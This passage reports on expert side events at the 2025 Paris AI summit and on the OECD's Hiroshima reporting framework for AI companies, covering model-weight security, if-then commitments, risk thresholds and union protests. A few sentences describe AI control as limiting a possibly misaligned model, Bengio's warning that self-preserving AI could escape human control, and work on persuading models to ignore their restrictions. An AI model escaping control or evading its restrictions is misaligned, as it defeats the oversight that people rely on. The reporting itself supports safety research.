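The Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai, where Hodes is a fellow, led the work on GRASP. CeSIA, the French non-profit that held the Sorbonne side event on safety institutes, designed the classification and wrote software to automate part of the literature search. Apart Research and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance helped to review the literature. The Dubai school, the Future of Life Institute and a support centre in Tokyo funded the project, and the OECD's AI team developed the website. Zeng directs the Beijing institute, which the Chinese government left out of CnAISDA. Through GRASP, it worked with Western researchers on safety while China remained outside the Network's joint tests. A literature review is much easier to share than a test, because nobody has to hand over a model or trust a foreign laboratory's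 results.

GRASP grew out of a project called SAFE, run by the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body that joined forces with the OECD in mid-2024. GPAI's name is on Hodes and Corruble's report and the OECD's is on the website, but governments do not endorse the contents. According to a notice on the report's title page, it does not represent the positions of GPAI or OECD members, who did not have to approve it because GPAI planned it before the merger.

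The members never had to decide on the report, so they did not reject it. Governments asked for the work when they put SAFE into GPAI's 2024 plan at a summit in India in December 2023, but they did not adopt what the experts produced. A minister can cite the report as an expert study carried out under an intergovernmental project, but not as OECD policy. It lacks the standing of the OECD's AI principles, to which 50 countries adhere.

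The notice's explanation is not entirely satisfying. *SAFE Project*, by NICT, the Japanese research institute that houses the Tokyo centre, shows that most of the work came after the merger. The centre invited about 400 experts to apply, chose 18 and held the first full meeting in October 2024. NICT also wrote that the report and database were going through approval at the OECD and GPAI, with publication expected later in 2025. The two accounts are consistent if that approval was permission to publish and the notice is about endorsement of the contents, but neither document says so.

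SAFE produced a second report, GPAI's *Assuring AI in 2025* (2025), which reviews the work of the safety institutes and the Network and recommends how to check generative models in future. The original plan for SAFE was to identify the available safety measures, assess whether they work, and present them to member governments. GRASP largely accomplished the first step. The second, which would have been the most useful to an official choosing between measures, was still mostly undone when SAFE ended.

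SAFE also ended early. According to NICT, the Tokyo centre finished its work on SAFE at the end of 2024, about six weeks before the launch in Paris, and turned to a new project in 2025. According to the post on the OECD's website, the database would be updated continuously, but Hodes and Corruble made the schedule depend on funding, and their published report still has a placeholder where the database's address should be. It is unclear whether anyone still maintains GRASP. One of its main aims was to join the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, but when Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, described that catalogue and a new call for safety tools to a panel in February 2026, he did not mention GRASP. If the updates have stopped, its list of safeguards omits whatever researchers have learned about AI agents since early 2025.

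### The Paris AI Security Forum

The other meeting took place at the Pavillon Royal in western Paris, from 10 am to 7 pm, with drinks until midnight. Nitarshan Rajkumar, Jacob Lagerros and Caleb Parikh organised it. Rajkumar had co-founded the British AI Safety Institute and was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund and FAR.AI, an American research non-profit, ran the event. The AI Security Forum had planned for 150 people, and around 200 attended, according to FAR.AI's account, *Paris AI Security Forum 2025* (2025).

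This event was only loosely invitation-only. AI Security Forum's *[Public] Paris Event Invite kit* contains ready-made messages for people to send to their contacts, with a link to an application form and advice to apply if in doubt. The organisers then chose among the applicants, much as IASEAI had done. They particularly wanted security engineers, who are hardly mentioned in accounts of the week's other gatherings.

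Sella Nevo of RAND, an American research organisation, and Dan Lahav, head of the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), gave the keynote. Drawing on RAND's research, they warned that states and other well-funded attackers were already looking for weaknesses in AI systems, and argued that developers had to build their defences before a serious attack. Irregular's *The AI Security Landscape* (2025) describes the forum as a satellite event of the summit, though it was not an official side event.

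### Why weights matter

Training a frontier AI model takes an enormous amount of computing power, but the result is a set of files containing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who copies those files can run the model without repeating the training, and much of the forum's programme depends on this fact.

A company that keeps its weights private can refuse certain requests, watch for misuse and close an offender's account. Someone who steals the weights avoids these controls and can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. As with an open model, nobody can then recall the copies. Unlike an open release, though, theft takes the choice to publish away from the developer, so even people who support open models, as Fu Ying did that week, have a reason to want private weights kept secure.

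It also affects promises about safety. A company may decide that a model is too dangerous to release, and a government institute may test it and agree, but that protects nobody once someone has stolen the files.

Several speakers proposed hardware protections. Mike Bursell of the Confidential Computing Consortium described chips with a sealed area in which a model can run without outsiders reading or altering it. The chip can also produce a cryptographic proof of which software is running there. David Dalrymple (known as davidad) of ARIA, a British government research agency, went further with flexHEG, a proposal to build safeguards for AI into the hardware itself. He based it on an American military research project on software engineered to be free of exploitable bugs. These ideas could eventually let one country check what another is doing with its chips without seeing its secrets. But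 they depend on new equipment, so they offer little protection to models running on chips that companies already own.

### Commitments with a trigger

Chris Painter, policy director of METR, an American organisation that tests frontier models, spoke about if-then commitments, in which a developer names a dangerous capability in advance and promises certain protections if a model acquires it. For example, a company might promise that if a model can substantially help someone make a biological weapon, it will not deploy the model until the company's security can withstand a well-funded criminal group. The company tests each new model for the dangerous capability to determine which protections it needs.

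Conditional commitments are attractive because people who disagree about the future of AI can accept the same one. Those who doubt that AI will ever be so capable give up nothing by promising precautions in case it is, and those who expect it soon get a promise they expect to matter. The companies' frameworks that followed the Seoul summit are based on this idea.

Painter discussed the hardest version, in which a company promises security strong enough to stop a determined state. He described the difficulty of setting clear thresholds and called for peer review and rigorous policies. Such security also takes a long time to build, so a company that waits for the test result before starting will have to halt its work for a long period or break its promise. In practice it has to start well before the trigger, when the spending is hardest to justify to investors. Keeping the promise may also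 put it behind rivals that made none. These pressures support Painter's suggestion that governments might eventually have to step in, since a state can impose the same rule on every developer and knows more than a company does about how other states attack.

Bengio made a related argument about the EU's code of practice, which he called a necessary first step but far from enough. He warned that without stronger regulation, AI systems that seek power and try to preserve themselves could escape human control. He had been making this case all week, but this audience worked in cybersecurity and could see an AI model as another possible intruder.

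Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, turned that comparison into a method called AI control. Most safety research tries to give a model the right goals. In AI control, the developer assumes that this may have failed and limits the damage a model could do if it acted against the developer, as an intelligence agency limits what any one employee can see and do. The method is useful while nobody can reliably check a model's goals. It becomes harder to apply as models grow more capable than the people and programs that supervise them.

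Two speakers came from the British institute. Xander Davies described its work on safeguards against outside attack, including attempts to persuade a model to ignore its restrictions. Mahmoud Ghanem explained how it was replacing simple hacking puzzles with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with varied machines and active defenders. A model that solves puzzles may still fail in a real company's network, and a test without defenders gives a government little evidence of how quickly someone would notice the attack. The cyber ranges were the next stage of the institute's own work, while the Network's joint test that week still relied on a benchmark of separate tasks.

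The remaining talks ranged from nuclear strategy and biological models to robots that attackers could push into unsafe behaviour. Austin Carson of the non-profit SeedAI complained that Washington was slow to legislate on AI security. FAR.AI later published recordings of most of the programme. Its page of recordings, also called *Paris AI Security Forum 2025* (2025), lists 16 sessions.

### Two audiences on one Sunday

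Bengio is the only person known to have taken part in both meetings. The overlap was probably larger, since the comparison uses only six names from AI Safety Connect, and someone could easily have attended the forum in the morning and AI Safety Connect in the evening. Judging by the known speakers, the meetings still drew on different circles. AI Safety Connect had prominent scientists from China and the West, along with people who fund and organise AI safety work. The forum had engineers and people from security companies and American think tanks, and none of its listed speakers came from a Chinese institution.

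The difference affected how each meeting approached foreign governments. At AI Safety Connect, China was a partner whose researchers had helped to build the database. At the forum, foreign states were discussed mostly as possible thieves of AI models, and Gregory Allen of CSIS discussed China's progress in military AI. Both views can be right, but it is hard to act on both, because the secrecy that protects a model from theft also makes it harder for another country to check that the model is safe. In the forum's programme, only the hardware proposals offered a way round this problem.

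Neither meeting had a minister among its known speakers. At the forum, Davies and Ghanem were technical staff in the British government, and Dalrymple would be a third official if his public research agency counts as government. The forum had also advertised Lauro Langosco, a technology expert at the European Commission's AI Office, but FAR.AI lists no session by him. None of AI Safety Connect's known speakers was an official, so the technical forum had more officials on its known programme than the meeting about international governance, though a full list of speakers for AI Safety Connect might change that.

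The forum's invitation counted RAND as part of government, but RAND is an independent organisation, though it does a great deal of work for American agencies. In a later announcement, the AI Security Forum listed the American departments of Homeland Security and Commerce among those represented at past events in Paris and at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas, but did not specify which department attended which event. Commerce, at least, seems more likely to have attended in Las Vegas, because it housed the American safety institute, whose staff reportedly had their trips to Paris cancelled.

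Governments already considered the forum's subject their business, as Britain's renaming of its institute soon afterwards suggests, though the forum had no known part in that decision. A minister who did not want to discuss human extinction could still discuss the theft of valuable technology by a foreign power, and some of the same precautions would apply to both.

### AI Safety Connect finds its ministers

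AI Safety Connect met again, in New York, in late September 2025 during the UN General Assembly, this time with official support. Electronics Media's *AI Safety Connect advances the discussion around AI risks* (2025) lists the UN missions of Singapore, Canada and Brazil as co-hosts, along with the UN Development Programme. The organisers now included FAR.AI, which had co-run the rival event in Paris, and Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded. The speakers also changed.

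| Meeting | Planned size | Ministers and other senior officials on the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, 9 February 2025 | Unknown | None known |
| New York, September 2025 | About 100 | Finland's foreign minister, Singapore's digital minister, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, a director general from South Korea |
| New Delhi, 17 February 2026 | About 250 | The Dutch prime minister |
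| New Delhi, 20 February 2026 (panel) | Unknown | The digital ministers of Singapore and Malaysia, the OECD's secretary-general, a vice-president of the World Bank |

In New York, the officials mostly stated principles. Elina Valtonen, the Finnish minister, said that countries must use AI in accordance with human rights and humanitarian law, and Josephine Teo of Singapore said that public trust has to be earned. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, went further, arguing that some systems should never be built. He supported the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for international limits on AI. The organisers had put the campaign on the programme, and more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had endorsed it. AI Safety Connect brought ministers and campaigners together, but none of the four officials endorsed the call in the remarks that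 Communications of the ACM reports.

A panel on safety institutes came closer to practical cooperation. It included an adviser to the Canadian institute, a director at Singapore's media and technology regulator, and Qian Xiao, vice-dean of the Tsinghua institute that had helped organise CnAISDA's launch. Qian and the Singaporean director both wanted outside partners to review their research, a modest request that China and members of the Network had few other places to make together. The week ended with a reception at the Yale Club, which 187 people attended, according to AI Safety Connect.

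The third meeting, held with IASEAI during the AI summit in New Delhi, was the largest. AI Safety Connect arranged talks in the morning, then technical and policy sessions, including a fair for safety tools and a workshop on defining unacceptable risks. Its listed supporters were the Future of Life Institute, the Minderoo Foundation, AISTOF and Sympatico Ventures. Dick Schoof, the Dutch prime minister, spoke about what national leaders can do for AI safety.

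The transcript published by Digital Watch shows that the panel three days later had more substance than the speeches in New York. Eileen Donahoe, a former American diplomat and the founder of Sympatico Ventures, asked whether countries should set up an international centre to respond to AI incidents. Cormann suggested starting with reporting. If companies shared their failures and near misses, he said, a centre could grow out of that system and pass alerts between governments and laboratories. Companies that reported in good faith would need protection from legal and commercial penalties. He also said that "occasionally we should actually pause" to test and audit AI systems, but did not say who should pause or what would trigger it. Few people of his rank had said anything like it at the Paris summit a year before.

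Teo compared AI with airport safety, drawing on her earlier work on Singapore's role as an air hub. A very large aircraft disturbs the air so much that the next one must wait before taking off. Experts have to work out the safe distance through studies, tests and simulations, including in bad weather, because a minister cannot choose it by instinct. Countries then need compatible rules, because an airline cannot easily work with a different distance at every airport. Teo's example shows how the standards missing from Russell's aeroplane might be developed, and why that takes so long. The comparison with AI is limited, however, because airports could study aircraft that already existed and changed slowly.

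Gobind Singh Deo, the Malaysian minister, said that standards and laws have little effect unless an agency can enforce them. Malaysia had used its 2025 chairmanship of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, to found a regional AI safety network, and he wanted each member to build up its own institutions first. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank worried about countries with too few experts to foresee new threats, and suggested that they learn from the large companies that attack their own systems to find weaknesses. Both spoke for countries that will mostly use models built by others, and they had practical reasons for attending that do not depend on any view about superintelligence.

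In a year, AI Safety Connect went from having no known government speakers to having a prime minister and several ministers speak. The most likely reasons are that it had diplomatic co-hosts in New York and that the organisers met wherever officials were already gathering. The organisers announced a fourth meeting for the UN General Assembly in 2026, but it is unclear whether it took place. AI Safety Connect plans to follow the summits to Switzerland in 2027.

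### The forum's later meetings

The AI Security Forum kept more to its specialist audience. In 2025 it planned a meeting in Tel Aviv, where Rajkumar was to speak on how small countries can lead in AI security. It planned another for 9 July at the National Press Club in Washington, aimed more directly at people in policy and national security. On 7 August it returned to Las Vegas alongside DEF CON, with about 200 places, according to the forum. Themes there included AI as an insider risk and using hardware to verify what a developer is doing, both of which had featured in Paris.

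FAR.AI held a separate conference on AI policy in Washington on 31 May and 1 June 2025 for more than 150 people. Bill Foster, a member of Congress, presented a bill there that would require advanced chips to report their location, to make them harder to smuggle abroad. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, also spoke.

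## The OECD's reporting framework for AI companies and its expert panels

The OECD lent its headquarters to IASEAI on 6 and 7 February. On 7 February it also launched a system under which companies publish reports on how they manage the risks of advanced AI. The same morning it held a panel with the British safety institute on when those risks should trigger action, and on 11 February it hosted an afternoon event on standards and audits. By the end of November 2026, 44 organisations had used the reporting system, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta and xAI have never filed a report. The OECD does not check the reports.

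### The Hiroshima code

The reports show how companies follow a code of conduct that the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, issued in October 2023. Japan chaired the group that year and had opened talks on generative AI at its Hiroshima summit, so the code and related work are called the Hiroshima AI Process. In the code, the G7 asks developers of advanced AI to take 11 actions, including finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly, marking AI-generated content and helping to write technical standards. One action, quoted in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), is to share evaluation reports and information on "dangerous, intended or unintended capabilities".

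The code is voluntary, and at first companies had no formal way to adopt it. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) noted that companies had signed up to national commitments but not to the code. In March 2024 the G7 promised to monitor how companies applied the code, and the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) records that the G7 asked the OECD for a method. Twenty organisations in ten countries tested the resulting questionnaire, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

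At the launch, the OECD named thirteen companies that had pledged to complete the reporting framework. Six were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) and seven were Japanese (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank).

### Thirty-nine questions

The original questionnaire had seven sections. The examples below paraphrase one question from each.

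| Section | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risks | 8 | How do you define an unreasonable risk? |
| Managing risks and securing information | 8 | How do you protect unreleased model weights? |
| Transparency about AI systems | 5 | Do you publish what your systems can and cannot do? |
| Governance and incidents | 8 | How do you tell others about incidents and misuse? |
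| Marking AI content | 2 | How do users know they are dealing with AI? |
| Safety research | 4 | What research do you fund on social and environmental risks? |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Do you support digital education? |

Most questions are open-ended, with no limit on the length of answers, and companies choose whether to describe a single model or the whole organisation. The OECD publishes the answers in full on its website, under the company's name, without reviewing or verifying them first. Its staff later analyse the reports together and describe common practices, but they do not grade individual companies. Companies that report gain recognition under a Hiroshima "brand". The OECD stresses that the brand does not certify compliance with the code.

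### Who has reported

All thirteen companies kept their promise, although Amazon's report appeared more than six months after the April 2025 deadline. The OECD's list shows 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Most of the thirteen reported again in 2026. Amazon, Preferred Networks and SoftBank had pledged to do so as well, but their new reports had not appeared by the end of November.

The 44 organisations include telephone companies, small consultancies, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea, so the total is a poor measure of how much of frontier AI the system covers. Among the developers of leading models, Meta and xAI have not reported, and Mistral AI pledged in May 2026 to report but has not yet done so. No Chinese developer has reported either, probably because the eligibility rules require an organisation to be based in a country that belongs to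 the OECD or GPAI or adheres to the OECD's AI principles.

Cohere, a Canadian developer, first appeared on the list in October 2026. Its vice-president of research, Sara Hooker, had discussed the system at the Grand Palais on 10 February 2025, in an hour-long panel on voluntary commitments chaired by the OECD's Audrey Plonk. According to interface's *Voluntary AI Commitments at the Paris AI Action Summit*, the other speakers included Takuo Imagawa, a Japanese vice-minister. So the summit itself did spend some time on the companies' promises. MLex reports that Hooker had doubts about how actionable such promises would be in the long run, but liked the OECD's idea of asking everyone the same questions. McDermid, who was also on the panel, says it reached no firm conclusions.

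### OpenAI on biological weapons

The first three answers in OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) cover what the company would do if one of its models could help someone make a biological weapon.

In the first answer, OpenAI describes two levels of capability. It must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks before it deploys a model that reaches "High", and before it further develops one that reaches "Critical". These are if-then commitments like those Chris Painter discussed at the Paris AI Security Forum. In the second answer, OpenAI says it tests models for chemical, biological and hacking abilities, and for the ability to act autonomously. In the third, it lists outsiders who have helped with testing, including the American and British safety institutes, and says that more than 100 external red teamers, with experience of 29 countries, worked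 on GPT-4o before its launch.

In its report, OpenAI describes its two levels and what each one blocks, and names outside bodies that might be able to confirm some of the testing. It does not explain there what a model would have to do to count as "High" in biology, or what makes a safeguard sufficient. The number of red teamers measures effort, but judging the risk requires knowing what they found. OpenAI refers to its published system cards for some of those results. It also usefully warns that a model's behaviour can change after further training, so an old risk score may no longer hold.

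All this is a fair outline of a policy, but it would not let anyone determine whether OpenAI had followed it.

Anthropic's answers were much less detailed. In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), 32 of the 39 answers only refer the reader to other pages on the company's website. When asked how it classifies risks, Anthropic replied with one sentence naming the section of its "Transparency Hub" to consult. The hub may well contain more than a short answer could, and the company can keep it current, but updates are a drawback for anyone who wants a record of what Anthropic said in April 2025. Many of the answers refer to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page, which now describes a safety policy that the company revised in February 2026.

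### What the reviewers found

In September 2025, the OECD (2025) found from the first 20 reports that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, and it saw a cultural shift towards voluntary openness. However, the OECD had designed the reporting system and was relying on companies' descriptions of themselves. Hersey (2025) discussed the same analysis in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* and pointed to wide differences between the reports, blaming them partly on the form's loose structure.

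Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) carried out a more independent review, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two Washington research organisations. They read the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, one focused on a particular model and ten mixed the two, so two reports might not be directly comparable.

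Bogen and colleagues found most answers general and hard to verify. Companies seldom distinguished current practices from planned ones. They described safety tests but rarely gave results, such as error rates, that would show whether the tests worked. Large developers under intense public scrutiny could have given the most detail, but they sometimes gave less than others and relied on their own published documents, as Anthropic had. These shortcomings were partly due to the questions, many of which asked whether a company did something but not how.

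Brookings receives money from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the reviewers had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the review came out. These ties give little reason to doubt the findings, which are not flattering to those companies. The ties could matter more for the recommendations, which are mild. The reviewers want clearer guidance, some numerical questions and a note of which parts of a report an outsider has audited, but they do not propose making reports compulsory.

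They also found benefits that the published text does not show. Filling in the form can make a company decide who is responsible for what, and a less experienced company may discover gaps in its procedures. This is plausible, but the evidence comes mostly from the companies that took part.

### The second version

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework in Paris, alongside a G7 ministerial meeting chaired by France. The OECD (2026) says the new form has separate questions for those who develop models and those who build applications or only use them. It is also simpler for small firms and covers AI agents. More than 50 organisations promised to complete it, but fewer than half had done so by the end of November. Ten French organisations reported in 2026, up from none in 2025.

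The new form deals with some of the confusion over who should answer what, but Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) find in *Unmitigated?* that it still does not ask companies which risks they face and which safeguard addresses each one. Their study suggests that companies tend to discuss familiar risks when they can choose for themselves. They searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among the general-purpose AI developers in that group, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment.

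Saeri and colleagues see voluntary reports as a possible first step towards something stronger, as they were for carbon emissions. Companies first reported emissions in their own formats, then a common format emerged, and some governments made it compulsory. When Britain required listed companies to include emissions in their annual reports, those companies cut them by about 8 per cent relative to European competitors. The comparison is encouraging, but there is no unit like tonnes of emissions for measuring the risk that a model will help a terrorist. The OECD's other event on 7 February was about this problem.

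### Two kinds of threshold

In this debate, a threshold is a point fixed in advance at which a developer has to take extra precautions. At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the European Union agreed on the aim of identifying thresholds for frontier AI. The OECD followed up with a public consultation and a survey of experts. *AI risk thresholds*, a paper by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, drew on nuclear power and aviation and urged governments to agree on next steps at the Paris summit. The Paris summit's declaration contained no thresholds.

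The simplest kind is based on computing power. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, using a common rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the amount of training text raises the total to about 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

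Such a rule is attractive because developers know in advance whether it applies to them. It needs no expert judgement about danger, and it exempts small developers. But it measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do. If engineers find a way to train the second model with half the computation, the total falls back to 6 × 10^24, and the rule no longer covers a model with the same abilities. A small model trained on biological data might be dangerous even if its training used far less computation than the threshold. A computing threshold is therefore better for deciding which models to examine first than for deciding which are safe.

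OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels and the Critical Capability Levels in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* are another kind of threshold, based on capability. They are closer to what people worry about, because they depend on whether a model can do something harmful, however little it cost to train. Governments can run the tests too. But a full test has to wait until the model exists, and a weak test may miss an ability that a determined user would find. The company that sets the threshold usually also judges whether its model has crossed it.

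### The panel at Palaiseau

The thresholds panel met at the Institut Polytechnique in Palaiseau, south of Paris, from 10 a.m. to noon. The launch of the reporting system began at OECD headquarters at 11:30, so nobody could attend both events in full in person. According to the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, the speakers included Jade Leung, chief technical officer of the British institute, Jan Brauner of the EU's AI Office, and staff from Google DeepMind and Meta. Specialists in nuclear safety and aerospace engineering also took part.

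The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises the discussion without attributing views to individuals. The discussion began with the precise thresholds used in older industries. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. At that rate, a fleet flying ten million hours a year would have an average of one such failure per century. Participants doubted that anyone could calculate a similar figure for frontier AI, which changes constantly, has many uses and has a short record of accidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people started discussing thresholds for it.

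The reply shows that regulators can choose a target without waiting for decades of data. Checking whether a developer has met it is harder. An aircraft engineer can test parts separately and calculate how their failures might combine, but nobody can yet do this with the billions of numbers inside a language model.

Participants also discussed how to estimate risk from a model's capabilities. A test might show that a model helps beginners with one step in making a weapon. To estimate the probability of an attack from that result, a government would also need to know how many people would try, how often they would fail at the other steps, and whether the developer's safeguards would stop them. Developers estimate these factors differently, which helps explain why their thresholds differ. The panel saw value in studies with human participants, partly because such studies can reveal risks that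 nobody had thought to test for.

Developers' frameworks mostly cover the same dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, and models acting on their own. Some participants took this as an emerging consensus, but others warned of groupthink. There was also a warning against treating these dangers alike, since cybercrime is well established and autonomous AI is a newer worry. Any threshold depends on a judgement about how safe is safe enough, and expressing the threshold as a precise probability can make that judgement look like a technical finding.

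The organisers ended with a list of open questions, including what to do when a model crosses a threshold. That is a large gap, because without a planned response a threshold only measures the model. The officials on the panel were specialists who could use the discussion in their own work, but they had no mandate to agree on an answer. Progress since then has been uneven. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still recommended that Meta make its thresholds measurable and have its safety framework audited.

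### Audits and standards

A half-day meeting at OECD headquarters on 11 February combined three official side events and covered audits, among other subjects. The OECD hosted it with SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates developers' risk management; the UN human rights office's B-Tech Project on technology companies; and the AI Standards Hub, a British centre. Attendance was by invitation only.

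SaferAI's panel discussed how to make developers' safety frameworks auditable. An auditor can check a promise only if it is specific. A promise to run a named test and stop at a given score would be easy to check, but one to use "safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk" would give an auditor little to check. The panelists were Kilian Gross of the European Commission, Agnès Delaborde, who had chaired the summit's working group on safety, and representatives of the Frontier Model Forum and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. The Commission was then overseeing the code of practice for general-purpose AI, so Gross was one of the few officials that week who could use such advice immediately.

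Standards bodies can supply the missing detail by writing down what a competent test or risk assessment involves, so that each company does not have to invent its own. Two panels discussed standards, one on the state of AI standards worldwide and another on how human rights groups can help write them. The AI Standards Hub's *AI Action Summit side event* listed Elham Tabassi of NIST for the first panel, but the OECD's *Shaping the Future of AI Governance*, published after the event, does not include her among the speakers. Nobody has given a reason, but NIST also housed the American AI safety institute, whose staff reportedly had their trips cancelled. Tabassi later moved to Brookings and helped write its review of the OECD reports.

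The B-Tech session instead concerned pressure from investors in AI companies. Its speakers included Denmark's acting technology ambassador, the EU's ambassador to the OECD and a representative of the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Large shareholders can ask a company for information that it would not volunteer on an OECD form, but they have less influence over privately held developers, which OpenAI and Anthropic were at the time. The organisers published recordings of all the sessions, but no joint conclusions are known.

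That evening Renaissance Numérique, Microsoft and the French business group Impact AI held an invitation-only roundtable at a Paris law firm on what AI can learn from other high-risk industries. Van de Blankevoort (2025) reports in *Towards a Global Cooperation Around AI Safety* that Natasha Crampton of Microsoft could count on one or two hands the companies well established in outside AI testing. She thought customers' trust gave developers a commercial reason to behave well. Yoshua Bengio, who had opened the event by presenting his report, thought competition pushed them the other way and wanted legal liability to counter it. Plonk said that the OECD's work on common reporting would succeed only if industry took part.

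## The French counter-summit and the street protests

Two camps opposed the summit outright, whereas the organisers of the expert events wanted to work with governments or companies. PauseAI, an international volunteer movement, thinks advanced AI may escape human control and wants developers to stop training more powerful systems until they know how to keep them safe. It called protests in 18 cities. French unions, artists and rights groups objected to AI already in use, which they blamed for lost jobs, worse public services, discrimination and environmental damage. They held a counter-summit near the Grand Palais and launched a coalition called Hiatus. There is no sign that the two camps worked together, and no elected politician is confirmed to have attended any of these events.

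### An afternoon at the Théâtre de la Concorde

Éric Sadin, a philosopher who writes about digital technology, had the idea for the counter-summit and organised it with the Syndicat national des journalistes (SNJ), a journalists' union, in particular Éric Barbier, a newspaper reporter who follows generative AI for the union. It took place on the afternoon of Monday 10 February at the Théâtre de la Concorde, about 400 metres from the Grand Palais, under the title "For a humanism of our time". *Sommet IA* (Pillaudin, 2025), an article in the art newspaper *Le Quotidien de l'Art*, gives the dates as 10 and 11 February. But the Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices (2025), a group of 19 authors' and artists' organisations that supported the event, mentions only the afternoon of the 10th, and Outgoing's listing, *Contre-sommet de l’IA*, also gives only that date.

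Pillaudin counted about thirty speakers, including researchers, journalists, scriptwriters, actors and translators. Sadin later said a crowd had come. Nobody has published an attendance figure or said who paid for the event.

Anne Hidalgo, then mayor of Paris, is the only elected politician linked to the counter-summit. Nouvel Hay's *Un contre-sommet de l’I.A* (2025), published in January, announced that she and the actor Vincent Elbaz would attend. No report of the event mentions Hidalgo, but Elbaz came and told the audience about film scripts written partly by ChatGPT. He admitted that he acts in films that use AI for some scenes.

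Sadin wanted to hear from people who already worked with AI, because he thought entrepreneurs and engineers were judging a technology in which they had a stake. VOA's *On sidelines of AI Summit in Paris, unions denounce its harmful effects* (2025) gives the fullest account of what these workers said. Sandrine Larizza, of the CGT union at the public employment service France Travail, said generative AI now answered unemployed people's emails in place of staff and sent them large numbers of cut-price subcontracting offers. France Travail had announced a partnership with Mistral AI a few days earlier. Marie Vairon, who leads a union at the French post office, said around 40 AI projects were being tested with postal workers. She said a scheduling tool in general use since 2023 had produced no conclusive results. The post office's bank already had a conversational robot, Lucy, that handled some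 300,000 calls a month, and she feared that generative AI would next start coaching the bank's advisers.

The teachers' representatives were less hostile to the technology. Stéphanie de Vanssay of the UNSA union said pupils used chatbots whether teachers liked it or not, so schools urgently needed to explain how and why to use them. Her colleague Béatrice Laurent argued that children learn to think critically by dealing with other people, and said a baby given a tablet that plays nursery rhymes will not learn to speak. The previous Thursday, the education minister, Élisabeth Borne, had announced a call for tenders for an AI for teachers, along with training and a charter on its use.

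Testimony like this is good evidence that a tool has changed somebody's job, but weaker evidence of how common the change is or what caused it. Larizza believed her employer used AI to make staff work faster and to reduce their number, but a public service under pressure to save money might have cut staff anyway. Habib El Kettani, of the IT workers' union Solidaires Informatique, said automation had been under way for about ten years, long before ChatGPT.

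The head of the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, was also less alarmed about jobs. The Globe Post's *Paris Summit Grapples With Real-World Impact of AI* (2025) reports that the agency chief said the same day that AI was more likely to widen gaps between men and women than to destroy jobs on a large scale at once. This forecast covers whole economies in the near term, so it does not contradict a postal worker's account of her own workplace.

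### The argument over paying artists

Sadin had set out his reasoning in an article for the Australian weekly Green Left. He thinks the term "artificial intelligence" obscures the differences between three kinds of system. The first kind improves a technical process, such as the energy use of an aircraft, and leaves people in charge. The second interprets a situation and recommends what to do, which gives it authority over people, especially at work. The third, generative systems, has produced sentences, images and sounds since late 2022. In his view, the last two now dominate, and together they take over the abilities that make people human.

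This led Sadin to oppose a demand by many artists, and by the bodies that collect their royalties, that AI developers pay for the works they use. In *Sommet de l'intelligence artificielle*, an open letter published by the writers' society SGDL, authors and performers welcomed the summit and asked it to deal with copyright. Sadin replied that anyone who asks for payment has already accepted machines that create.

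Sadin's objection to the licence fee has some force for future work. The fee pays translators for books they have already translated, but does little for those whose publishers now send them machine output to correct at a lower rate, a practice Sadin described. Refusing the fee does not stop that practice either. Sadin proposed instead that each profession draft a charter of minimum demands, nationally and internationally, and prepare for a struggle. A charter binds employers only if they sign it or a union can force them to accept it, so the plan depended on the strength of the unions.

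The culture minister, Rachida Dati, responded to the moderate demand on 8 February by promising a national consultation on an ethical market that respected copyright, Pillaudin reports. No minister is known to have replied to the counter-summit. Sadin had written that he had little faith in lawmakers, most of whom he considered dazzled by digital innovation and worn down by lobbyists, and his plan did not depend on persuading them.

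### The Hiatus coalition

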